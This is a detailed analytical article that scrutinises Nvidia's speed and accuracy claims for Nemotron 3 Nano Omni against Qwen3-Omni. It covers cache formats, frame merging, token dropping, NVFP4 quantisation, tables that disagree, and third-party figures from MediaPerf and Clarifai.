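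This estimate covers only the time spent reading memory, and 4-bit arithmetic can also be faster. In a separate test with single images, Nvidia's model had 7.5 times as much throughput in NVFP4 as in BF16, so the number format alone can make a very large difference in some conditions. The model's lead over Qwen3-Omni on documents is the same size only by coincidence.

The cache format could matter more than the weight format. In its model card, Nvidia tells users to set an 8-bit cache when they run the FP8 or NVFP4 version. vLLM normally uses a 16-bit cache unless the user or the model's settings specify otherwise. If Nvidia left Qwen3-Omni on that default, an 8-bit cache could have let it serve up to twice as many users, and Nemotron's lead on documents might have been closer to four times. If Nvidia used an 8-bit cache for both models, this objection doesn't apply.

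### Long inputs and one target speed

Nvidia's video test used 512 frames, which is more than it recommends in most of its own guidance:

| Nvidia's guidance | Number of frames |
|---|---|
| Input limits for 1080p video | Up to 128 |
| Input limits for lower resolutions, such as 720p | 256 |
| Tuning advice for GPUs with 80 GB of memory | 128 to 512 |
| Sample command in the vLLM post | 512 |
| Maximum during training | 256 |

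A customer could therefore follow Nvidia's advice and still use 512 frames, but 512 is the upper end of the range. At two frames per second, the rate on the model card, 512 frames cover more than four minutes, twice the officially supported video length. The frame limits also depend on resolution, and the frames in the speed test were small.

Nvidia's model has an advantage on long inputs because its cache grows much more slowly with input length than Qwen3-Omni's. A test with 128 or 256 frames would probably have produced a smaller lead.

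Such long inputs also exceed the context limits in Qwen's examples for vLLM, which are 32,768 tokens on one GPU and 65,536 on four. A request in the document test takes about 57,200 tokens, which is over the one-GPU limit. If the 512 frames gave Qwen3-Omni about 75,000 tokens, the video test exceeded even the four-GPU limit. Nvidia must have raised the limits or given Qwen3-Omni fewer tokens. Qwen may have chosen its limits for GPUs with less memory than a B200, so a longer context isn't necessarily unfair.

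The document test is more realistic, because a 32-page input is ordinary for someone who searches reports. So the 7.5-times result is a better guide to long-document work than the nine-times result is to video, provided the answers are also long.

The ratio also depends on the target speed. In Nvidia's tests, Qwen3-Omni never exceeds 210 tokens per second, even with one user. At a target of 250, it couldn't serve any users, so the ratio would be infinite. Nvidia's target of 50 is only about a quarter of Qwen3-Omni's top speed, so the company didn't choose an extreme case.

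Fifty tokens per second is more than 2,000 words per minute, about nine times a typical reading speed. A slower target would let Qwen3-Omni serve more users and probably reduce Nemotron's lead. But a fast target makes sense if the output is mostly reasoning, which the user has to wait for, or if another program will use the answer.

Nvidia's technical blog post plots throughput against user speed for both workloads, but the ratios in the text describe only one point on each curve. Nvidia gives them as "up to" figures, so the lead is probably smaller at other points.

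In the same post, Nvidia writes that the improvement "is not a synthetic benchmark artifact" and that it reflects efficiency in real workloads. The test has some realistic features, such as long documents and many simultaneous users. But every request in a workload had the same amount of input and output, whereas a real service handles a mix of short and long requests.

### One GPU and one rival

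Nvidia tested only the B200, which has dedicated circuits for NVFP4 arithmetic. The model also supports Nvidia's older H100 and A100 GPUs, which lack those circuits. Customers with those GPUs may prefer the FP8 or BF16 version, and they can't tell from the B200 result how large the lead would be on their hardware.

The lead could be larger on some older GPUs. Loading Qwen3-Omni in FP8 on a card with 80 GB of memory might leave about 40 GB for requests. That is enough for seven of the document requests with a 16-bit cache, or 14 with an 8-bit one. Nvidia's model would have room for more than 150, although other limits would apply long before that.

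Both models ran on the same build of vLLM, which removes one common source of unfairness, but vLLM could still be better tuned for one than the other. Nvidia's engineers worked with the vLLM team to add Nvidia's model, which the company advertises as running with specially optimised code. Qwen3-Omni may not have been tuned as much for the B200.

Unlike Nvidia's model, Qwen3-Omni can also produce speech. Qwen's instructions say that vLLM's server runs only the part that writes text, so speech output probably didn't slow Qwen3-Omni down in the test.

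One comparison can't support a claim about open omni models in general. Qwen3-Omni uses attention in all 48 of its layers, which puts it at a particular disadvantage with long inputs. Nvidia's lead could be much smaller against an omni model with a smaller cache.

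## Experiments on what makes the model faster and what accuracy it costs

Together, frame merging and token dropping shorten the wait for the first token on a long video by a third and lower accuracy by about half a point. Nvidia measured this by switching each one on and off in its own model. Storing most of the weights in 4 bits raises output throughput much more, by up to 7.5 times. Its effect on accuracy is less certain, because the figures in two tables in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* differ by several points.

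### How frame merging works

Without merging, the vision encoder cuts each frame into squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. Merging makes the encoder's first layer produce one list for the squares at the same position in two consecutive frames. Later layers then process half as many lists, so merging reduces computation in the encoder as well as in the language model.

The layer merges every pair of frames in the same way, whether or not anything moved between them. If a lamp is off in one frame and on in the next, the layer has to fit both states into the space of one frame. Nvidia used merging during training, so the model was trained to work with merged frames.

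*OmniGround* (2026) describes a model from outside Nvidia that also groups frames in twos and halves its video tokens.

### How token dropping works

Token dropping happens later, between the encoder and the language model, and requires no change to the model's weights. The software takes these steps:

1. The encoder processes every merged pair of frames and produces one token for each position in the picture.
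2. The software compares each token with the token at the same position in the previous pair, and gives it a change score.
3. It gives every token in the first pair the maximum score, so that the language model always gets one complete picture.
4. It ranks the tokens of the whole video by score and drops the lowest-scoring share. At a dropping rate of 0.5, that is half of them.

The change score is the cosine dissimilarity of the two tokens:

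change score = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here *a* and *b* are the lists of numbers that make up the two tokens. The score is zero if the lists point in the same direction, and it rises as the angle between them grows.

Suppose a video has three merged pairs with four tokens each. At a rate of 0.5, the software keeps six of the 12 tokens. It keeps all four from the first pair, plus the two that changed most in the rest of the video. If both of those come from the last pair, the software drops the second pair completely.

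A still scene can therefore lose almost all its tokens, while a cut to a new scene keeps most of its tokens. The method may miss gradual changes because it compares each token only with its immediate predecessor. A slow sunset, for example, could score low at every step even though the sky ends up a different colour.

*Efficient Video Sampling* (Bagrov, Khvedchenia and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia, introduced the method of ranking tokens by change and compared it with dropping tokens at random. Both were tested on a model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, with 75% of the tokens removed. On MVBench, a test of video understanding, ranking by change beat random dropping by about three points. On Video-MME, random dropping did better by 0.5 to 1.0 points, although the paper describes its method as consistently better. A stable Video-MME score after dropping tokens may therefore mean only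 that the test's questions don't need many of them.

### Counting the tokens

Nvidia's test video has 512 frames of 512 × 512 pixels. The model splits each frame into 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares and reduces these to 256 tokens.

| Setting | Calculation | Calculated tokens | Tokens Nvidia reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 512 × 256 | 131,072 | About 141,000 |
| Merging | 256 × 256 | 65,536 | About 75,000 |
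| Merging, then dropping half | 65,536 ÷ 2 | 32,768 | About 42,000 |

The reported figures are 9,000 to 10,000 tokens higher in every row, which is 18 or 19 extra tokens per original frame. Nvidia doesn't explain these tokens, but they are probably text that accompanies the frames, such as time markers. Neither technique removes them, so the total falls by 70% rather than 75%.

### Switching each technique on and off

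Nvidia tested all four combinations on the BF16 checkpoint with reasoning off and a dropping rate of 0.5. It averaged three runs on each of Daily-Omni, WorldSense, Video-MME and LongVideoBench. It measured time to first token separately on the 512-frame video, with one request at a time.

| Setting | Average accuracy, 128 frames | Average accuracy, 256 frames | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
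| Neither | 66.2 | 66.7 | 7,969 ms |
| Dropping only | 66.2 | 66.9 | 6,452 ms |
| Merging only | 66.1 | 66.6 | 5,984 ms |
| Both | 65.8 | 66.3 | 5,313 ms |

With both techniques on, the wait is 33% shorter and average accuracy is 0.4 points lower at either number of frames. At 256 frames, accuracy falls by 1.2 points on Daily-Omni and 1.3 on LongVideoBench, barely changes on WorldSense, and rises by a point on Video-MME. The Daily-Omni drop is about 15 questions. If results with and without the techniques differed on a tenth of the questions, the drop's standard error would be 0.9 points, so some of it could be chance.

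Fewer tokens per frame also let a user sample more frames. With both techniques on, 256 frames take half as many video tokens as 128 frames with neither, and the model scores slightly higher (66.3% against 66.2%). For a user with a fixed token budget, the techniques did not reduce accuracy in this test.

It is unclear how Nvidia ran the model without merging. If it used the same weights, which it had trained with merging, the unmerged setting may have been at a disadvantage, and merging could reduce accuracy more than the comparison shows. If it trained a second model, ordinary differences between training runs could be as large as the measured effect of merging.

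### Why the wait falls by only a third

The language model receives 70% fewer tokens, but the first output token arrives only 33% sooner. Nvidia's four timings give a rough estimate of what takes up the rest of the time.

Dropping alone removes 65,536 tokens and saves 1,517 ms, or about 23 ms per thousand tokens. When added to merging, it removes another 32,768 tokens and saves another 671 ms, or about 20 ms per thousand. At those rates, the language model would take roughly 0.9 seconds to process the remaining 42,000 tokens.

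Merging alone gives the language model about as many tokens as dropping alone, but is 468 ms faster. That difference is probably the time merging saves in the encoder. If merging halves the encoder's work, the encoder still takes about half a second with merging.

These two parts add up to about 1.4 of the 5.3 seconds. Most of the other four seconds probably goes to decoding the video and preparing its frames, which neither technique speeds up. The document test supports this, since the model received more tokens (49,152) and still produced its first output token after about 1.3 seconds. But that test used the NVFP4 checkpoint, and Nvidia doesn't name the GPU it used for the video timings.

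Bagrov and colleagues found a similar limit in their smaller model. Dropping 95% of the tokens cut the language model's part of the wait from 189 to 14 ms, but the total wait fell only from 314 to 141 ms because the encoder still had to process every frame.

With a dropping rate of 0.5, Nvidia measured a reduction in the time to first token for video of 19% without merging and 11% with it. The model card, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B A3B Reasoning BF16*, is therefore misleading when it states that this rate halves the time. The claim may refer only to the language model's part of that time.

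Token dropping sped up the previous model, Nemotron Nano V2 VL, by more. Nvidia (2025) tested it with 128 video frames on an RTX Pro 6000 SE, a data-centre GPU. Dropping half the tokens cut the wait from 4,131 to 2,699 ms, or 35%, and raised throughput from 34 to 65 tokens per second. Accuracy did not fall on either video benchmark. The older model uses all 12 billion of its parameters for every token, so dropping a token saves more computation.

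### How far dropping can go

Nvidia also varied the dropping rate, with merging on and in BF16:

| Dropping rate | Average accuracy, 128 frames | Average accuracy, 256 frames | LongVideoBench, 256 frames | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 5,984 ms |
| 0.5 | 65.8 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 5,313 ms |
| 0.6 | 65.7 | 66.6 | 66.5 | 5,173 ms |
| 0.7 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 5,124 ms |
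| 0.8 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 5,182 ms |
| 0.9 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 61.0 | 4,883 ms |
| 0.95 | 60.3 | 61.4 | 57.9 | 4,804 ms |

Average accuracy is nearly flat up to a rate of 0.7 and clearly worse at 0.9 and above. LongVideoBench is the most sensitive of the four benchmarks, losing 1.8 points at 0.7 and more than nine at 0.95. WorldSense loses only 2.5 points at 0.95.

There is little reason to raise the rate above 0.6. Going from 0.6 to 0.95 shortens the wait by less than 0.4 seconds and lowers accuracy by more than five points. Higher rates do save memory, which matters more on a small GPU or with many users.

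At very high rates, the protected first pair also takes up much of the remaining tokens. A 128-frame video has 64 merged pairs, and a rate of 0.95 keeps only 3.2 pairs' worth of tokens. The first pair takes nearly a third of those, even if it has little to do with the question.

Other researchers have also removed half the video tokens with a small loss in performance. In *Unified Spatio-Temporal Token Scoring for Efficient Video VLMs*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small module to choose which tokens to drop. Average performance across 13 video tasks fell by 0.7%, and they report a 62% gain in efficiency. Unlike Nvidia's method, the module requires training, but it can also remove tokens inside the encoder.

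### The NVFP4 recipe

Nvidia stores different parts of the NVFP4 checkpoint at different precisions:

| Bits per weight | Parts of the model |
|---|---|
| 4 | Routed experts, the blocks that the router chooses between |
| 8 | Shared experts, which process every token; the input and output stages of the Mamba layers; the output stage of the attention layers |
| 16 | The rest of the language model, both encoders and the adapters that connect them to it |

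A 4-bit number in this format can take only a few sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. To make these useful, the format divides the weights into groups of 16 and gives each group an 8-bit scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.12, a scale of 0.02 represents it exactly as 6 × 0.02. A weight of 0.09 would need 4.5 × 0.02, so it becomes 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. (Another scale, for the whole block of weights, keeps the group scales in range.)

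The group scales add half a bit per weight, bringing the routed experts to 4.5 bits. Including the 8-bit and 16-bit parts, the average is 4.98 bits per weight, and the file shrinks from 61.5 to 20.9 GB. Rounding the routed experts saves the most because they hold most of the parameters. It is probably also the safest choice, since an error in one expert affects only the tokens routed to it.

Converting the previous model's language model to NVFP4 lowered the DocVQA score by 1.8 points. Nvidia then trained the 4-bit version to imitate the 16-bit one, which reduced the drop to 0.3 points. Nvidia doesn't mention such training for the new model, where it kept more parts at higher precision instead.

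### What NVFP4 gains and costs

On one B200 GPU, with each user getting 150 tokens per second, the NVFP4 version produced 18,200 tokens per second in total and the BF16 version produced 2,400, so one GPU can serve about 121 users with NVFP4 and 16 with BF16. Each request contained one image and used reasoning.

The gain is much larger than the threefold reduction in file size, probably because of the target speed. At 150 tokens per second, each step can take at most 6.7 milliseconds, and a B200 can read about 53 GB in that time. The language model takes up nearly 60 GB in BF16, so the GPU can't read all of it in time and can only serve groups of users small enough to leave some experts unused. In NVFP4, the GPU can read the whole model in less than half the time. At 50 tokens per second per user, the target in the nine-times test, the GPU could read either version in time, so the gain from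 NVFP4 would probably be smaller.

NVFP4 shortens the wait before the answer much less. With merging and dropping on, the wait for the 512-frame video is 5,083 ms in NVFP4 and 5,313 ms in BF16, a difference of 4%.

Nvidia compared the accuracy of its three checkpoints with reasoning off. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 46.1 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
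| OCRBench v2, English | 65.8 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| OCRBench v2, Chinese | 52.0 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| CharXiv (reasoning questions) | 49.1 | 48.1 | 48.0 |
| Video-MME | 70.8 | 69.4 | 69.6 |
| Daily-Omni | 74.5 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| WorldSense | 55.2 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| MMAU | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| **Average of all 11 tests** | **60.6** | **60.2** | **60.2** |

Both smaller versions, FP8 and 4-bit, lose about 0.4 points on average, and their word error rate in speech recognition hardly changes. The 4-bit weights therefore seem to lower accuracy hardly more than FP8 does. Part of the loss may come from something the two versions share, such as the 8-bit key-value cache.

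Nvidia published no such comparison with reasoning on, the setting in which the model scored 57.5% on MMLongBench-Doc. Rounding could do more harm there, because a small error early in thousands of tokens of reasoning can affect everything after it. Nvidia does report a median loss of less than 1% across 25 benchmarks, including text tests, but it lists only 13 of them.

### Two tables that disagree

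Nvidia repeated the on-off experiment with the NVFP4 checkpoint and got much lower scores on the two benchmarks that combine picture and sound. Where Nvidia tested both 128 and 256 frames, the table below gives the range of scores. Reasoning was off in all tests shown.

| Model and test | Daily-Omni | WorldSense |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, on-off experiment, neither technique | 74.7–74.8 | 54.5–54.8 |
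| BF16, comparison of checkpoints | 74.5 | 55.2 |
| NVFP4, on-off experiment, neither technique | 71.7 | 52.5–53.3 |
| NVFP4, on-off experiment, both techniques | 70.7–70.8 | 52.5–52.7 |
| NVFP4, comparison of checkpoints | 74.2 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct, as listed by Nvidia | 71.9 | 54.0 |

Whether Nemotron 3 Nano Omni scores above or below Qwen3-Omni depends on which table is used. In the on-off experiment, the NVFP4 version with both techniques trails Qwen3-Omni by about 1.2 points on Daily-Omni and 1.4 on WorldSense. In the comparison of checkpoints, it leads by 2.3 and 0.6. If the two models' errors are independent, each gap is less than twice its standard error, so even the lower scores are compatible with equal accuracy, but they don't support the claim that Nemotron leads.

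The disagreement between the tables is harder to explain by chance. Even with both merging and dropping turned off, the NVFP4 score on Daily-Omni is 2.5 points lower in the on-off experiment than in the other table, a difference of about 30 questions. If the two tests gave different results on a tenth of the questions, this difference would be almost three standard errors.

Several explanations are possible:

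- **Merging and dropping.** Nvidia doesn't state whether dropping was on in the comparison of checkpoints. But together the two techniques cost the NVFP4 version only about a point on Daily-Omni, so they can't account for most of the gap.
- **Number of frames or wording of prompts.** The BF16 scores nearly agree between the tables, and going from 128 to 256 frames barely changes the NVFP4 scores on Daily-Omni. A general difference in the test setup is therefore unlikely.
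- **Format of the key-value cache.** Nvidia used an 8-bit cache in its NVFP4 recipe but doesn't give the format for the on-off experiment. A difference there should also affect long videos without sound.
- **Handling of sound.** In the on-off experiment, NVFP4 alone costs three points on Daily-Omni and 1.5 to 2 on WorldSense. On Video-MME, which Nvidia lists as a vision test, the score rises slightly. On LongVideoBench it falls by 0.2 to 1.0 points.

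Nvidia doesn't mention the discrepancy, but the last explanation fits best. Nvidia may have run the on-off experiment on an earlier 4-bit version that also rounded the audio encoder, or with software that mishandled sound in that version. The comparison of checkpoints shows almost no loss on MMAU or in speech recognition, so the published checkpoint probably doesn't have this fault. If so, the higher scores are closer to what users will get.

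Nvidia recommends the low-scoring combination. The launch command on its model card loads the NVFP4 checkpoint with a dropping rate of 0.5, and vLLM's recipe of the same name also drops half the tokens.

Someone could settle this by running the published NVFP4 and BF16 checkpoints on Daily-Omni and WorldSense using the same software, with merging on and half the tokens dropped. Repeating the NVFP4 run without sound would show whether sound is the cause, and repeating it with a 16-bit cache would test whether the cache is. These runs need only one large GPU.

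Another run would be needed to measure accuracy at the settings behind the nine-times claim. That speed test used 512 frames and outputs of 8,000 tokens, while the accuracy tests above stop at 256 frames and have reasoning off. Qwen3-Omni would also need a new score, because Nvidia ran it in FP8 for the speed test and there is no published accuracy figure for it in that format.

### Does Qwen3-Omni merge frames too?

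Qwen3-Omni almost certainly merges frames too, so frame merging can't explain Nvidia's lead over it. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* states that the model's vision encoder comes from Qwen3-VL. MaxText, an open-source library that supports Qwen3-Omni, sets the number of frames per token group to two in its code for the model. A settings file in a third party's copy of the model, *preprocessor config*, has the same value, along with image squares 16 pixels wide and a fourfold reduction in tokens. With those settings, Qwen3-Omni also turns a 512-frame video into 65,536 tokens, unless the software shrinks the frames first.

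In Nvidia's speed test in April, Qwen3-Omni probably had to process every video token, while Nvidia's model dropped half. vLLM's documentation from June 2026 does not list token dropping among the optional features that its Qwen3-Omni code supports. A thread on vLLM's forum, *Is there a plan for EVS to support Qwen3VL*, mentions support for the related Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL families, but not for Qwen3-Omni.

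It is unclear how much of the ninefold lead comes from token dropping, because Nvidia compared speeds with and without it only for single requests. If dropping speeds up a busy GPU by about 11%, as it does a single request, the lead without it would be about eightfold. If the language model's processing of input were the only bottleneck, having to process 75,000 tokens instead of 42,000 would reduce the lead to about fivefold.

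The 7.5-times lead on documents points to the upper end of that range, since neither technique speeds up the processing of still pages. According to *TimeLens* (2025), the encoder in the Qwen2.5-VL design duplicates a still image so that it has two frames to merge.

Nvidia's experiments isolate only one of the other possible causes of the lead on documents, the number format, and they do so only on single images at a different target speed. Running the FP8 version of Nvidia's model in the document test would show how much of the 7.5-times lead depends on NVFP4. Isolating the effect of the Mamba layers would be much more expensive, because Nvidia would have to train a second model with ordinary attention layers in their place.

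## Tests by others: MediaPerf and later measurements

MediaPerf, the sixth leaderboard in Nvidia's claim, is the only one that Nvidia says it leads on speed and cost rather than accuracy. It is less independent than the other five because it was developed as part of a collaboration with Nvidia. Clarifai, which hosts AI models, has published another speed figure of more than 400 tokens per second. Neither result tests the claim that Nvidia's model has nine times the throughput of Qwen3-Omni.

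### Who built MediaPerf

Coactive, a company that uses AI to search and label large video libraries, developed MediaPerf. Coactive co-founder Will Gaviria Rojas discussed the benchmark in an interview at a broadcasting trade fair nine days before Nvidia released the model. NAB Show's (2026) summary of the interview lists the development of MediaPerf, along with the use of GPUs to process video, under Coactive's "collaboration with NVIDIA".

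In its technical blog post, Nvidia calls MediaPerf an "open industry benchmark" and doesn't mention this collaboration. A benchmark for media companies benefits from engineers who know how to process video efficiently, and the collaboration doesn't make the results wrong. But a partner can influence which tasks a benchmark includes and how it counts costs, even if nobody intends to favour one model.

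### Two versions of the claim

Nvidia makes different claims about MediaPerf in two places:

| Where | Claim | Limited to open models? | Limited to one task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical blog post | Highest throughput | No | No |
| Technical blog post | Lowest cost | No | Yes, tagging whole videos |
| Technical report | Most cost-efficient | Yes | No |

All three can be true. If its model had been the cheapest on every task, Nvidia would probably have said so in the blog post. A closed model may therefore have cost less on some other task, which would still leave Nvidia's as the cheapest open one. "Cost-efficient" could also mean the best quality for the money, in which case the claim in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* is not about cost alone.

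Nvidia gives no margins in either text, so the runner-up could be 1% slower or several times slower. It also doesn't name the GPU, whoever ran the test or the competing models, so readers can't tell whether Qwen3-Omni was among them.

### Why the fastest model may not be the cheapest

For a model that runs on a rented GPU, the computing cost is:

cost per video = GPU price per hour / videos processed per hour

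Higher throughput lowers the cost only if the GPU's price stays the same. In this made-up example, model A processes 2.4 times as many videos per hour as model B but costs 25% more per video:

| | GPU price per hour | Videos per hour | Cost per 1,000 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $6 | 600 | $10 |
| Model B | $2 | 250 | $8 |

Closed models add another difficulty because their developers usually charge per token. Suppose a closed model costs $12 per 1,000 videos. Model A costs $10 if its GPU is always busy, but $20 if the customer has only enough videos to keep the GPU busy half the time. To match the closed model's price, model A must process at least 500 videos per hour, or 83% of its capacity.

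A cost ranking that includes both kinds of model therefore depends on the GPU price and on how busy the tester assumes the GPU will be. Nvidia gives neither figure for MediaPerf. A film studio with a huge archive could keep a GPU busy for weeks and might get the lowest possible cost. A small agency that tags 50 videos a day would probably pay less per video for a service that charges by the token.

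### Quality can matter more than computing cost

Nvidia gives no MediaPerf quality scores in either text. Speed and cost are hard to interpret without them, because a model can tag videos quickly and cheaply but inaccurately.

Testers usually grade tags by precision, the share of the model's tags that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct tags that the model finds. Suppose the correct tags for a car advertisement are "car", "mountain", "snow", "family" and "dog". A model that answers "car", "snow", "dog" and "beach" has three of its four tags right, so its precision is 75%. It found three of the five correct tags, so its recall is 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

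F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 67%

A model can raise its precision by giving only its highest-confidence tags, or raise its recall by giving many low-confidence ones. F1 penalises both strategies because low precision or low recall lowers the score.

Errors can easily cost more than the computing. In the example above, model B costs 0.2 cents less per video than model A. If the company pays someone $20 an hour to check the tags, that saving covers about a third of a second of that person's time. A slightly more accurate model would be worth more, even if its computing cost were several times higher.

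Some companies don't check the tags, for instance when they only want to make an old archive searchable. They save the cost of checking, but low recall means searches miss relevant videos, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### Tagging depends little on output speed

A list of tags might need only about 50 tokens, compared with the 8,000 in the test behind the nine-times figure.

Judging by Nvidia's own timings, output speed matters little when the model only writes short tags for a video. With frame merging and token dropping on, the NVFP4 version took about 5.1 seconds to process a 512-frame video and produce its first token. At 500 tokens per second, writing 50 tokens of tags would add 0.1 seconds, or about 2% of the total time.

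Even at its slower output speed, Qwen3-Omni would generate 50 tokens in less than 0.3 seconds. If both models needed the same time to process the video, Nvidia's lead would be under 4%.

These figures are for one video at a time, but a service that tags many videos can prepare one while the GPU processes another. Reasoning would also increase the GPU's share of the time, since generating 1,000 reasoning tokens would add two seconds per video.

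A high rank for tagging throughput mostly reflects how efficiently a model and its software process video. The rank can't confirm the nine-times figure, even if the measurements are sound, but it is more relevant than that figure to media companies, because they often need short answers about many videos.

The interactivity target also matters less for tagging a video archive. No one reads the tags as they are generated, so the operator can load the GPU as heavily as possible and measure throughput in videos finished per hour.

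### Clarifai's 400 tokens per second

Clarifai (2026) offered the model on the day of its release and advertised "400+ tokens per second". The company doesn't give the GPU, number format, input or number of simultaneous users. The figure is almost certainly the speed for one user, since Nvidia reports a total of 5,000 tokens per second for many users on a single B200.

Nvidia reports more than 500 tokens per second for one user on that GPU, so Clarifai's figure is in a similar range. An 8,000-token answer takes 20 seconds at 400 tokens per second and 16 seconds at 500.

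The figure isn't enough to identify the hardware Clarifai used. The company lists the H100, H200 and B200 as GPUs that can run the model, and the H100 has the slowest memory of the three, at about 3,350 GB per second in its fastest common version. In BF16, the model's 3 billion active parameters take up about 6 GB, so an H100 could read them about 560 times per second. In theory, even the slowest GPU with the largest format could produce 400 tokens per second, although real systems fall short of the theoretical limit.

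Clarifai also uses speculative decoding, which can exceed the limit by producing several tokens per pass of the full model. A small, fast program predicts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in a single pass. It keeps the predictions up to the first mistake and replaces the mistake with its own token. If every prediction is correct, it adds one more token. The process then repeats.

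If each guess has the same chance *a* of being right and the program makes *k* guesses at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is:

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With four guessed tokens per pass, the model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass if 80% of guesses are right and 1.9 if half are. The real gain is smaller because guessing and checking take time. But the same model on the same GPU could be much faster on predictable text, such as a standard form, than on an unusual question. Clarifai doesn't say what text its figure is based on.

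Speculative decoding also helps less on a busy GPU, because checking the guessed tokens competes with other users' requests. With only one user, the GPU spends much of its time fetching weights and can check a few guessed tokens in little extra time. In a mixture-of-experts model, those tokens may also need different experts, so the GPU must fetch more weights to check them.

For these reasons, Clarifai's figure can't show how many users one GPU could serve at 50 tokens per second each, which is what the nine-times claim depends on. Clarifai's 400 tokens per second is about twice the 175 to 210 that Nvidia measured for Qwen3-Omni, but the comparison isn't fair because Nvidia used different software and possibly a different GPU. Speculative decoding could also speed up Qwen3-Omni.

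### Clarifai's other figures

Clarifai also writes that the model has "roughly 2x higher throughput on average" and needs about 2.5 times less compute for video. Clarifai doesn't name a rival model or describe a test. Nvidia makes similar claims in its forum post, with figures of about three times and 2.75 times, so Clarifai may have taken its figures from Nvidia's launch material.

An average of two and a maximum of nine can both be correct, but they probably come from different comparisons. If the model had nine times a rival's throughput on one workload, it would have to be no faster than that rival on seven others for the average to be two. Clarifai's figure more likely refers to a different rival, perhaps Nvidia's previous model.

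Clarifai points to accuracy improvements over earlier Nemotron models on OCRBench v2, OCR-Reasoning, MathVista and OSWorld. All four benchmarks are in Nvidia's own table of results. OSWorld, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer, shows the largest improvement, from 11.1% for Nemotron Nano V2 VL to 47.4%. Clarifai doesn't say that it repeated any of these tests, so the scores don't count as outside evidence.

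### Repeating the comparison with Qwen3-Omni

An outside team could repeat Nvidia's speed comparison fairly easily, because both models are open and vLLM is free. The team would run each model on one B200 and add simulated users until the average speed per user fell to 50 tokens per second.

At that speed, an 8,000-token answer takes 160 seconds, so five rounds of requests would take about 15 minutes, including input processing. Testing both models on both workloads with six numbers of users would require 24 such runs, or about six hours.

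The main difficulty is that Nvidia doesn't fully specify how it ran Qwen3-Omni. A tester would have to try both an 8-bit and a 16-bit key-value cache, and run Nvidia's model with and without token dropping. Also running the video test with 50-token answers would show how much of Nvidia's lead remains for short-answer work such as tagging.
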